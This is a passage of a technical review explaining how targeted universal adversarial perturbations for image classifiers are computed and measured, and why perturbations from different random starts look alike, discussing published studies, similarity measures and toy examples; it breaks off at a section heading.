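# Why universal adversarial perturbations for one target class look alike, and what has been tried to vary them

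## What is a universal perturbation aimed at one class, and how is it computed?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern of pixel changes that, when added to images, makes a classifier mislabel most of them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea and showed that one pattern, faint enough for a person to overlook, could change the predicted label of roughly 78 to 94 per cent of unseen photographs, depending on the network. An attacker can also choose the wrong label in advance, so that the classifier labels photographs of trucks, dogs and mushrooms all as "bird". For a given target class, computing the perturbation from different starting points tends to produce patterns that look alike, as *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) illustrated with a few pictures.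 Researchers have tried several ways to get more variety, with mixed results.

### Classifiers, perturbations and size limits

An image classifier is a function that takes the numbers making up an image and returns one score, called a logit, for each possible class. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the usual input size for networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, consists of 150,528 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. $f(x)$ denotes the logits of an image $x$, and $f_k(x)$ denotes the logit of class $k$. The predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest logit, and the softmax formula $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$ converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

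An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to the pixel values of an image $x$ that makes a classifier mislabel $x+\delta$, although a person would still give the image its original label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the class that the classifier should output (the target class, $t$), from untargeted attacks, where any incorrect class will do.

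Two norms are common measures of how small a perturbation is. The ℓ2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the perturbation's ordinary length as a vector, so a limit on it restricts the changes to all values taken together. The ℓ∞ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it applies to each value separately. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 or an ℓ∞ norm of 10, with pixel values from 0 to 255; an average image in their validation set has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000. Park and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 norm of 6.0 or an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 6.0, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each by about 4/255.

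The choice of norm affects how the finished pattern looks. Under an ℓ2 limit, a stronger perturbation in one region leaves less for the others, so the optimisation leaves regions of little use nearly blank. Under an ℓ∞ limit, leaving a region blank does not allow a stronger perturbation elsewhere. Park and colleagues found recognisable shapes under both limits, but under ℓ∞ the rest of the picture had far more energy and a different texture. Setting the weak regions of the ℓ∞ patterns to zero, or pasting copies of the most effective patches over them, made the attack less successful, so these regions do contribute something in combination with the rest.

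### What makes a perturbation universal, and how to score it

A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ used for all images, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation is optimised separately for each image. To compute a universal perturbation, one optimises $\delta$ over a base set of $K$ images and then tests it on images outside that set. With $K=1$, this procedure gives an ordinary perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mostly used 10,000 base images, ten per ImageNet class, but a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels GoogLeNet gave to more than 30 per cent of the validation images.

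Two rates measure success. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes to any other label,

$$\mathbb{P}\left[C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)\right],$$

and it compares the classifier with its own earlier output, whether or not that output was right. The attack success rate is the share of perturbed images that the classifier assigns to the target class,

$$\rho = \mathbb{P}\left[C(x+\delta)=t\right].$$

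The attack success rate and the fooling rate can differ for the same perturbation. With ten equally common classes and a perfect classifier, a perturbation that sends every image to "bird" has an attack success rate of 100 per cent but a fooling rate of 90 per cent, because the birds keep their label. A blank perturbation has a fooling rate of zero but an attack success rate of 10 per cent, because the birds are already classified as birds. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, leave images of the target class out of the attack success rate, so the blank perturbation would score zero. Park and colleagues include all images, so chance level on their ten-class data is 10 per cent. They set no threshold of $\rho$ above which a perturbation counts as universal, because they say it depends on context.

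### The targeted objective and projected gradient descent

Park and colleagues compute a targeted universal perturbation by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_t(x+\delta)$, which is close to zero when the classifier gives the target class a probability near one and grows as that probability falls. The expectation is an average over images, approximated in practice by averaging over the base set, and $p$ is 2 or ∞. The objective has no term for what $\delta$ looks like.

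The solver is projected gradient descent (PGD) on mini-batches. It begins from some initial $\delta$ and draws a small batch $B$ from the base set. With the network's weights frozen, backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, that is, how fast the loss would rise with each of the 150,528 values. The solver averages these gradients over the batch, takes a step of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction, and projects the result back inside the size limit:

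$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta-\eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),t)\Big).$$

For ℓ2, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ scales the perturbation down to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer. For ℓ∞, it clips each value to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The process then repeats with the next batch. Many implementations also normalise the gradient before the step, so that its magnitude does not affect the size of the step.

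A universal attack differs from an attack on a single image only in this averaging. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) turns ordinary PGD into a universal attack by replacing the loss on one image with the mean loss on $m$ images. Outside vision, *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies the same averaged step, in the direction that raises the error, to neural decoders for communication channels. A pixel change that lowers the loss on one image and raises it on another mostly cancels in the average, so the changes that accumulate are those that lower the loss across the batch.

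Park and colleagues used a step size of 2.0, batches of 128 or 256 images, and at most 100 passes through the base set. About five passes were enough when the base set was the whole training set. In a search over these settings, changing them had little effect on the success rate or how the perturbation looked, as long as the step size was neither too low nor too high and the run was long enough.

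The type of optimiser can matter more. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) compared several on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes, using untargeted attacks. Plain stochastic gradient descent produced a noisy pattern that cut the classifier's accuracy from 95.2 to 42.56 per cent. PGD and Adam, which normalise the gradient, cut it to between 13 and 14 per cent, and their patterns had clearer geometric structure and checkerboards. Two perturbations may therefore look different only because they came from different optimisers. When two from the same optimiser look alike, the optimiser may be part of the reason, along with the classifier.

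### The 2017 algorithm

The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is untargeted. It starts with $\delta=0$ and goes through the base set one image at a time. If $x_i+\delta$ still gets the original label of image $x_i$, the method finds the smallest change that would move $x_i+\delta$ across the nearest decision boundary (the surface in image space where the predicted label changes), adds this change to $\delta$ and projects the sum back inside the limit. Otherwise, it leaves $\delta$ unchanged. After each full pass, it computes the fooling rate on the base set and stops once that rate exceeds a chosen level.

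The smallest push comes from DeepFool, an earlier attack on single images that treats the logits as linear functions near the point in question. As Weng and colleagues write it out, for current label $c$ and every other class $k$ one takes the gap $g_k=f_k-f_c$ and its gradient $w_k=\nabla f_k-\nabla f_c$. The distance to the boundary with class $k$ is then about $|g_k|/\|w_k\|_2$. The class with the shortest distance, say $l$, supplies the push,

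$$\Delta\delta=\frac{|g_l|}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\,w_l .$$

Shafahi and colleagues point out that running this inner step for every image makes the method slow, and that its outer loop is not guaranteed to converge. They report learning a perturbation 13 times faster with mini-batch gradients.

The 2017 algorithm always starts from $\delta = 0$, so repeated runs on the same base set differ only in the order of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reshuffled the set to obtain several perturbations for the same network. Park and colleagues instead changed the initial $\delta$.

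The 2017 algorithm also has no target class. In the GoogLeNet experiment, most images still received one of a few dominant labels that nobody had chosen. Park and colleagues take this as a hint that untargeted perturbations may share the properties of targeted ones, but they did not study untargeted ones. Evidence about repetition from one paper therefore applies only tentatively to the other.

### The data and network behind the main observation

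Park and colleagues worked mainly with ImageNet-M10, which groups part of ImageNet into ten super-classes: dog, bird, insect, monkey, car, feline, truck, fruit, fungus and boat. Each super-class contains six of the original ImageNet classes, called sub-classes, for 60 in all. Going by WekaDeeplearning4j's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List*, the bird sub-classes are cock, hen, ostrich, brambling, goldfinch and house finch. The dataset comes with a software library named robustness, whose developers explain in *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* that such groupings keep much of ImageNet's richness without the difficulty of sorting images into 1,000 classes.

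With this kind of grouping, a classifier that has a single output for "bird" must give a high score to both ostriches and goldfinches, so an attacker who targets "bird" can succeed with features of either.

The network is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that correctly labels 95.7 per cent of the clean test images. Under ordinary adversarial perturbations within the limits given above, its accuracy falls below 1 per cent. A universal perturbation within the same limits works on only a fraction of the images. Park and colleagues also show perturbations for a different architecture (VGG11), for CIFAR-10 and for a classifier trained on all of ImageNet. This additional evidence is weaker, because on CIFAR-10 the optimisation sometimes failed for the bird and cat classes, and for full ImageNet they hand-picked the classes with the most striking patterns.

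### How a faint pattern becomes a picture

A perturbation of this size would look almost uniform if shown unprocessed, so Park and colleagues increase its contrast before printing it. They compute the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its values over all pixels and colour channels, clip the values at $\pm3\sigma$, and then shift and scale them to fill the display range of 0 to 1. If the perturbation uses its full ℓ2 allowance of 6.0, $\sigma$ is at most about 0.015, and stretching a range of $6\sigma$ to fill the display range multiplies the contrast by roughly eleven.

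In these pictures, Park and colleagues could make out dog and cat heads, birds, the outlines of cars and trucks, an insect and mushrooms. A motif is a recognisable local pattern like these, and a perturbation's spatial arrangement is the positions of its motifs.

Shifting and stretching the values cannot create a shape that was not already in them, but the procedure does distort comparisons. The contrast is an artefact, so a vivid cat's head on the page doesn't show what a person would notice on a perturbed photograph. Each perturbation also has its own $\sigma$, so a strong one and a weak one can look equally bold. The cut at $3\sigma$ flattens the strongest pixels, which under an ℓ2 limit tend to sit inside the motifs, so two perturbations that differ mainly in those peaks will look more similar than they are. Readers also notice whatever resembles an animal and overlook texture that may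 matter just as much to the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled their pictures for visibility too, so these problems are not limited to one paper.

### Inside the network

Some attempts to diversify perturbations work on the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. A convolutional layer has many filters, each a small grid of weights, often three by three. The layer slides each filter across its input and records how strongly the patch at each position matches the filter. The resulting map is called a channel, and a layer has one channel per filter. Early channels tend to respond to edges and colours, later ones to more complex parts. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, shifting a pattern in the input shifts its response in the map correspondingly, apart from effects of borders and coarser sampling.

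Pooling makes the maps coarser by replacing each small neighbourhood with its maximum or mean, so small shifts in position matter less. In a standard ResNet-18 with 224-pixel inputs, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels of seven by seven positions. A final pooling step averages each channel to one number, which discards where in the image the responses occurred. A linear layer then computes the logits from the 512 averages.

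The layer representation of an input is the set of activations that it produces at a given layer. The input may be a perturbed image $x+\delta$ or the perturbation $\delta$ by itself, and the choice can affect a comparison. Before the final pooling, a representation written out as one long vector keeps location, since the same response at the top left and at the bottom right fills different entries. The usual measure of how alike two such vectors $u$ and $v$ are is the normalised inner product, or cosine similarity,

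$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. It applies equally to two perturbations taken as lists of pixel values.

### Why anyone wants more than one

A single universal perturbation is enough for an attack, but researchers want collections of them for two reasons. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), mentions both when discussing methods that learn a whole distribution of perturbations. The first reason is to learn how the attacked model works and where it is weak. Each perturbation is one example of what moves the classifier towards a label. If the only example for "feline" shows cat heads, we can't tell whether fur or stripes would have worked as well.

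The other source is defence. In adversarial training, developers add perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a version of this with a pool of ten universal perturbations. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes universal perturbations as a tool both for evaluating classifiers and for making them more robust. For either purpose, the perturbations in a collection have to differ in ways that affect the classifier, and a new random start does not guarantee that.

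## Do independent runs give different perturbations?

In three papers, researchers computed universal perturbations for the same network more than once and found that the resulting patterns looked alike. However, two patterns can show the same kinds of shapes and still have almost nothing in common when compared pixel by pixel. The papers disagree about whether the visual comparison or the pixel-by-pixel one matters.

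### Three reports of repeated runs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their untargeted algorithm five times on GoogLeNet, reordering the base images each time. They describe the five perturbations as different, "although they exhibit a similar pattern". They reported that no pair had a normalised inner product above 0.1 and took this as a sign that one network has diverse universal perturbations. The paper gives only this ceiling, without the values for the ten individual pairs.

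Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues take the opposite view in the introduction to *NAG* (2018), stating that repeated runs of a given method produce perturbations that lie very close together, even with a different data order or initialisation. They name two such methods, the 2017 algorithm and *Fast Feature Fool* (2017), which computes a universal perturbation without using any images from the data. As support, they cite a figure and a count in their section on diversity. The figure shows perturbations that the 2017 algorithm produced for GoogLeNet, which they describe as very similar to each other, next to more varied ones from their own generator network.

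Mopuri and colleagues made the count on another network, VGG-F. They added perturbations to 50,000 validation images and recorded the labels the classifier gave. With ten perturbations from their generator, 257 of the 1,000 classes accounted for 95 per cent of the predictions, compared with 173 classes with the 2017 algorithm. The count measures the spread of labels predicted for the perturbed images, and the section gives no distances between perturbations. It has neither pictures nor counts for *Fast Feature Fool*.

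"Close" can hardly mean close in pixel values, if the 2017 inner products are right. Two perturbations $u$ and $v$ of equal length $r$ with cosine $c$ are

$$\|u-v\|_2=r\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

apart. For $c=0.1$ the distance is $1.34r$, and for two patterns at right angles it is $1.41r$. The GoogLeNet perturbations were thus at most about 5 per cent nearer to each other than orthogonal ones would be. The closeness that Mopuri and colleagues had in mind must lie in the look of the patterns or in the labels they produce. It is also unclear whether they recomputed the GoogLeNet patterns or reused the published ones, so the two figures may not be independent observations.

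Park and colleagues studied targeted perturbations in the appendix that prompted this report's title question. They ran projected gradient descent toward the target class "feline" from different initial patterns, under the ℓ2 limit, and printed the resulting perturbations in a row. They describe these as visually similar and say they noticed a lack of diversity throughout their investigations. The appendix gives no similarity scores, and the row covers only one target class.

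In a footnote, they dispute the 2017 interpretation. They doubt that an inner product between pixel values is the right measure of similarity, and think different universal perturbations probably carry highly similar signals. Their evidence is indirect. When they trained a network on images whose new labels matched only the universal perturbations added to them, it classified 23.2 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, against 74.5 per cent when the perturbations were ordinary ones. The signal could be this weak because every universal perturbation repeats the same few cues, or because the perturbations contain many different cues that each generalise badly. The footnote's conclusion is therefore only a reasonable guess.

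These reports used different optimisers and conditions, so their results are only partly comparable. The GoogLeNet runs varied the data order instead of the starting pattern, and they could produce any wrong label out of 1,000. Every cat run had to raise the same logit of a ten-class network, and this shared goal alone could make the results more alike.

Nobody has published inner products for the feline perturbations, so the puzzling combination of similar looks and small inner products has been reported only for the untargeted ones. The pixel cosines of the feline perturbations could be close to zero, as seems to be assumed in the footnote, or fairly large. If they are large, they are consistent with the similar looks and there is nothing to explain.

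### Repeated runs in newer work

Searches of arXiv turned up no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how similar universal perturbations from different random starts are. Several recent papers repeat an attack with different seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), but they compare only how well the attacks work. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), on universal attacks against the segmentation model SAM2, reports small fluctuations in attack performance over five seeds and three datasets. Its seeds also affected which images went into training and testing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports similar training curves for four seeds. These results don't show whether the patterns were alike, because unrelated patterns could perform as consistently as identical ones.

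Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, come nearer to the question because they compare changes inside a network. They optimise a small patch that disrupts a robot's vision system, average the change it causes in the encoder's output over 12 scenes, and compare this average with the changes in 36 other scenes. The changes share a common component across scenes. But they all come from the same patch, and learning about repeated runs would require comparing different patches on the same scene.

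By contrast, *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studied attacks on single images, running a randomised attack on each image with 1,000 seeds. Different seeds gave different successful perturbations, often with different sizes and objective values, which the paper takes as evidence of many local optima. Many different perturbations evidently work on a single image, but the experiments do not show how much of this variety would remain if one pattern had to work on thousands of images. Part of the evidence is also a pixel-by-pixel standard deviation, which would be large even if the runs had produced the same pattern in different places.

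### Does the classifier respond to the shapes that people recognise?

The resemblance between two perturbations would mean little if the classifier ignored the cat heads and reacted to some invisible texture. To test whether it does, Park and colleagues took 64 patches, each 80 by 80 pixels, from random positions in a finished perturbation. They added each patch on its own to the test images and recorded the attack success rate. One patch covers about 13 per cent of a 224 by 224 image, so the 64 patches overlap heavily and together cover nearly all of the pattern.

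They scaled the patches under the ℓ2 limit up to the norm of the strongest one, because these patches differ widely in strength and the stronger ones would otherwise have had an advantage. They then looked at the three patches with the highest success rates and the two with the lowest. For both kinds of limit, the patches that worked best alone were the easiest for a person to recognise as the target class.

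In a further test, the researchers took several crops from one perturbation for "bird" and multiplied each by a range of factors. The more recognisable crops had the stronger effect at every scale. None of the crops affected an adversarially trained network, however much they were amplified. A real bird's head, drawn strongly enough, should affect both that network and the ordinary one, so the crops seem to exploit a weakness of the ordinary network.

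The patch test makes the visual comparison more credible. If the recognisable regions account for most of a perturbation's success, then two perturbations full of cat heads probably rely on overlapping cues. But the researchers judged by eye which patches were recognisable, and they report no ratings by people who did not know the success rates. They also show only one perturbation per class, so the test ranks regions within a perturbation but does not compare regions between two feline perturbations. Two cat heads may look much the same to a person while the network responds to the ears in one and to the fur in the other.

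### How small is an inner product of 0.1?

To judge the 2017 figure one needs to know what unrelated patterns would score. Take a random direction in $d$ dimensions, written as a vector of length one. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each squared coordinate averages $1/d$. The cosine with any fixed direction is just one such coordinate after a rotation of the axes. Its typical size (the root mean square) is therefore

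$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general form of this fact. The projection of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions onto any fixed $m$-dimensional subspace has a squared length of about $m/d$.

For a 224 by 224 colour image ($d=150{,}528$), the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.0026, and an inner product of 0.1 is about 39 times as large. On this reading, if two perturbations actually had an inner product of 0.1, they would be far more similar than expected by chance, and the number that the 2017 paper offers as proof of diversity would be evidence of a common component.

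I would not put much weight on the factor of 39, however, and neither should a reader who wants to use it against the 2017 paper. <br>

The calculation assumes that all 150,528 values vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in a pattern with visible shapes tend to have similar values. This leaves fewer independent values and makes larger cosines more likely by chance. A pattern that was constant within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels would have 2,352 free values and a typical chance cosine of 0.021. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, it would have 588 free values and a typical chance cosine of 0.041, so a cosine of 0.1 would be only about 2.4 times the typical chance value.

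For random patterns that average to zero, the effective number of dimensions is approximately

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the patterns along their $i$-th principal direction. When all the variances are equal, this gives back $d$. When a few directions dominate, it can be very much smaller. The 2017 paper has no estimate of this kind, and its 0.1 is a ceiling anyway, so the figure fits both a small shared component and none at all.

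A cosine can also show how much two perturbations share. If they have equal length, contain the same component in the same place, and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine equals the common component's share of the squared length. A cosine of 0.1 therefore allows for a common component that makes up a tenth of the squared length. *PrivMark* (2026) describes a much higher value, from a generator network that was supposed to produce a separate perturbation for each image but in effect produced nearly the same one every time. The mean cosine between its outputs was 0.952, and a single direction held 93.6 per cent of their energy. Pixel cosines can thus detect duplicates that line up, and the GoogLeNet perturbations were clearly not duplicates of that kind.

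Perturbations can also have small inner products when they are all drawn from the same subspace. In their *Analysis*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identified a limited set of directions along which the decision boundaries of a small CIFAR-10 network curve in a way that helps an attacker. They then drew random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions. With a suitably small subspace, these vectors fooled the network on nearly 85 per cent of the validation images. The examples they show have pairwise inner products below 0.1, which they again call diversity.

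Two perturbations with a low inner product point in different directions, but they may still lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. Random vectors in an $m$-dimensional subspace have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt m$. With 400 dimensions, a number chosen here only for scale, the typical cosine is 0.05 and most pairs stay under 0.1. Such a subspace would still be small compared with the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images.

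By the 0.1 criterion, a universal perturbation and a shifted copy of itself could also count as two diverse perturbations. The pixel cosine between a finely detailed pattern and its shifted copy is usually close to zero, because their light areas no longer line up. Park and colleagues shifted finished perturbations across the image, wrapping them around at the edges. Averaged over ten perturbations for "bird", the shifted patterns kept a non-trivial attack success rate, while ordinary perturbations fell to chance level once the shift exceeded eight pixels.

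### An example with eight pixels

A toy example, invented for illustration and not taken from any experiment, shows how far the choice of measure can affect the answer. The "image" is a ring of eight pixels, so the pixel after the eighth is the first. Four perturbations of it are

- $A=(1,-1,0,0,0,0,0,0)$,
- $B=(0,0,0,0,1,-1,0,0)$, which is $A$ moved four places,
- $C=(1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0)$, a different motif,
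- $D=(-1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0)$, which is $A$ with its signs reversed.

The toy network is one layer with two channels. At each position $i$, channel 1 computes $\max(0,\delta_i-\delta_{i+1})$ and responds to a drop in value, while channel 2 computes $\max(0,\delta_i+\delta_{i+1})$ and responds to a bright pair. For $A$, channel 1 gives 2 at the first position and channel 2 gives 1 at the eighth, with zeros elsewhere. For $B$, both responses appear four places further on. For $C$, channel 1 gives 1 at the second position, and channel 2 gives 2 at the first, 1 at the second and 1 at the eighth.

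One can compare these responses in several ways. Flattening gives one vector of sixteen numbers. Pooling, here a sum over each channel, gives $(2,1)$ for $A$ and for $B$, and $(1,4)$ for $C$. (Averaging instead of adding would not change the cosines.) The Gram matrix is the table of inner products between channels,

$$G_{jk}=\sum_i F_{ji}F_{ki},$$

where $F_{ji}$ is the response of channel $j$ at position $i$. It records which features occur together but not where. Written out,

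$$G_A=G_B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row of the table below is a simple perceptual distance. At each position it scales the pair of channel responses to length one, takes the squared difference between the two perturbations, and averages over the eight positions. Unlike the cosines, it increases as two patterns become less alike.

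| Measure | A and B (same motif, moved) | A and C (different motif) | A and D (signs reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel cosine | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Flattened-layer cosine | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Pooled cosine | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Gram-matrix cosine | 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Perceptual distance | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The pixel cosine with $A$ is zero for both $B$, a moved copy of $A$, and $C$, a different motif. Comparing layer activations instead of pixels does not help if the comparison still depends on position. With the flattened layer, $C$ even scores as more similar to $A$ than $B$ does, because $A$ and $C$ happen to share a response at the eighth position. Only the pooled cosine and the Gram matrix treat $B$ as a copy of $A$.

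Pooling can also make different patterns seem the same. $D$ is the exact opposite of $A$ in every pixel, but its channel totals are also $(2,1)$, so the pooled cosine is 1. Their Gram matrices differ because $D$'s channels respond together at one position, while $A$'s never do. Since pooling ignores position, two perturbations with a high pooled score may not look alike.

A real network behaves only approximately like the ring. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so a shift that isn't a multiple of 32 pixels changes the responses as well as moving them. Shifted motifs can also run into the image borders. The pooled cosine between a perturbation and its shifted copy would therefore be somewhat below 1.

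### What other measures can and cannot detect

Measures based on layer representations need their own chance level. Many layers replace negative responses with zero, as the two channels above do, so the cosine between two representations cannot fall below zero, and unrelated inputs often score well above it, as the two different motifs did at 0.65. Unrelated inputs can also score high in other encoders. *SAM Meets UAP* (2023), which attacks the segmentation model SAM, reports a cosine of 0.55 between the encoder features of randomly paired images, and 0.40 between those of an image and its own perturbed version. It attributes the 0.55 to features that the encoder produces whatever the image. In such an encoder, a cosine of 0.5 between two perturbations could be below the average for unrelated inputs, though it would suggest a strong resemblance if that average were zero.

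The similarity score also depends on the network's input. Adding each of the two perturbations to the same photograph can raise the score, because the photograph contributes to both representations. Feeding in the perturbations alone avoids this, but a bare perturbation is unlike anything in the training data.

Even if a similarity score is well calibrated, perturbations that it rates as similar may behave differently. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compares whole networks instead of perturbations, and finds that measures of representational similarity can miss differences that lead to different predictions. The same could happen with perturbations, where a small difference in the representation may determine which images change their label.

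Perceptual distances aim to match human judgement, but the widely used LPIPS distance may be a poor substitute for comparing perturbations by eye, because it compares network responses position by position. LPIPS works roughly like the last row of the table, using several layers of a trained network and channel weights that its developers fitted to people's judgements of image patches. It tolerates small displacements, because later layers are coarse, but still treats a cat's head in the top left corner and the same head in the bottom right as a large difference. A person who says that two perturbations look alike is probably matching the heads and ignoring their positions.

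The label counts of Mopuri and colleagues avoid the problem of position, since they depend only on the classifier's output. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) uses the same approach to look for "sink labels" that attract most of the predictions, and reports a diversity 22.5 per cent higher on VGG-F. But the number of labels need not reflect how varied the perturbations are. Ten identical perturbations that each scatter the images over 257 labels have an average histogram covering 257 labels, while ten completely different ones that each send nearly every image to a single label of their own have one covering only about ten. For targeted perturbations the method is useless, because every successful one puts the images under the same label.

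*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) provides data on whether a correction learned from some perturbations works on others, though the paper had a different aim. The researchers used the 2017 algorithm to compute 25 perturbations for each norm and each of three networks. All of them had a fooling rate of at least 80 per cent. No two of the same type had a dot product above 0.15, so the researchers considered them significantly different from each other.

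They then trained a rectifier, a small network placed in front of the classifier and meant to undo the perturbation. The training set contained 20 of the 25 perturbations and 230 synthetic mixtures of those 20. They tested the rectifier on new images, half of them clean and half altered with the remaining five perturbations. With the rectifier in place, GoogLeNet reached 97.0 per cent of its clean accuracy against the ℓ2 perturbations and 95.6 per cent against the ℓ∞ ones. Training on one type and testing on the other gave 97.1 and 93.8 per cent.

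So the rectifier trained on 20 perturbations also worked on five that were nearly orthogonal to them. This would be surprising if the five had nothing in common with the 20. But a rectifier might simply learn to remove any faint texture that photographs lack, and then its success would be little evidence of shared content. Results across networks are some evidence against this explanation. On CaffeNet, Akhtar and colleagues restored 95.1 per cent of the clean accuracy after training the rectifier on CaffeNet's own ℓ2 perturbations, but only 72.0 per cent after training it on those for GoogLeNet. The rectifier seems to learn something specific to a particular network's perturbations, although a rectifier trained in front of one classifier may also work less well with another for unrelated reasons.

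## Why do different starting points lead to similar patterns?

No experiment has isolated the cause of the resemblance. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why universal perturbations exist, and each implies something about how similar the patterns from repeated runs should be. If the network behaved linearly, every run would produce the same pattern, pixel for pixel, whereas if the perturbations depend on the curvature of the network's decision boundaries, there should be many different solutions. The observed patterns fall somewhere between these predictions.

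### The linear case

Suppose the perturbation is so small that the loss on each image changes in proportion to it. Let $g$ be the average direction in which the loss towards the target class falls fastest,

$$g=-\mathbb{E}_x\left[\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x),t)\right],\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),t)\right]\approx\text{constant}-g\cdot\delta .$$

The attacker then wants $g\cdot\delta$ to be as large as possible. Under an ℓ2 limit it cannot exceed $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it reaches that value at only one point,

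$$\delta^*=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The starting point does not appear in the formula. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best choice is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of each entry of $g$. This choice is also unique if no entry of $g$ is zero.

A two-value "image" shows how the solver reaches $\delta^*$. Suppose $g=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $\varepsilon=5$, so $\delta^*=(3,4)$. Two runs start at right angles to each other, one from $(-5,0)$ and one from $(0,-5)$. Each step adds $g$ and, if the result is longer than 5, scales it back to length 5.

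| Step | Run from (−5, 0) | Run from (0, −5) | Angle between the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−5, 0) | (0, −5) | 90° |
| 1 | (−2, 4) | (3, −1) | 135° |
| 2 | (0.62, 4.96) | (4.47, 2.24) | 56° |
| 3 | (1.87, 4.64) | (3.84, 3.20) | 28° |
| 4 | (2.46, 4.35) | (3.44, 3.63) | 14° |
| 6 | (2.87, 4.10) | (3.11, 3.91) | 3.5° |

From the second step on, both runs are on the edge of the allowed disc. Every further step halves each run's angle to $g$, because the sum of two equally long vectors bisects the angle between them. Both runs therefore converge to $(3,4)$.

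The argument still holds if the loss is slightly curved. If the logits are linear in the pixels, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of $\delta$, so different runs cannot get stuck in separate local minima. With a deep network, the loss is not guaranteed to be convex. The network's units switch on and off as $\delta$ grows, which changes $g$, so two runs that start far apart may follow different gradients to different places.

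Taken literally, the linear case also predicts more similarity than has been observed. All runs would produce the same pattern, with every motif in the same place and pixel cosines of 1, whereas the cosines for the GoogLeNet perturbations stayed below 0.1. Those perturbations were untargeted, but Park and colleagues describe even their feline perturbations only as similar.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an experiment on CaffeNet. They compared their universal perturbation with several simpler patterns, including the sum of the separate adversarial perturbations for the base images. That sum resembles $\delta^*$ because it adds up the best small push for each image. At an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85 per cent of the images, and all the simpler patterns did much worse. A single averaged direction, computed at the unperturbed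 images, evidently misses most of what the full optimisation finds. The test is a little unfair to the linear case, because untargeted pushes lead towards many different classes and cancel more than pushes towards a single target class would.

The linear case may still matter at the beginning of a run. If the initial patterns are weak, all runs start near $\delta=0$ and their first steps follow nearly the same $g$. Park and colleagues do not give the size of their initial patterns. With their step size of 2.0 and a normalised gradient, the first step would be a third of the ℓ2 allowance, enough to outweigh a weak initial pattern. Starting at the full norm of 6.0 would better test whether the starting point matters.

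### Directions that many images share

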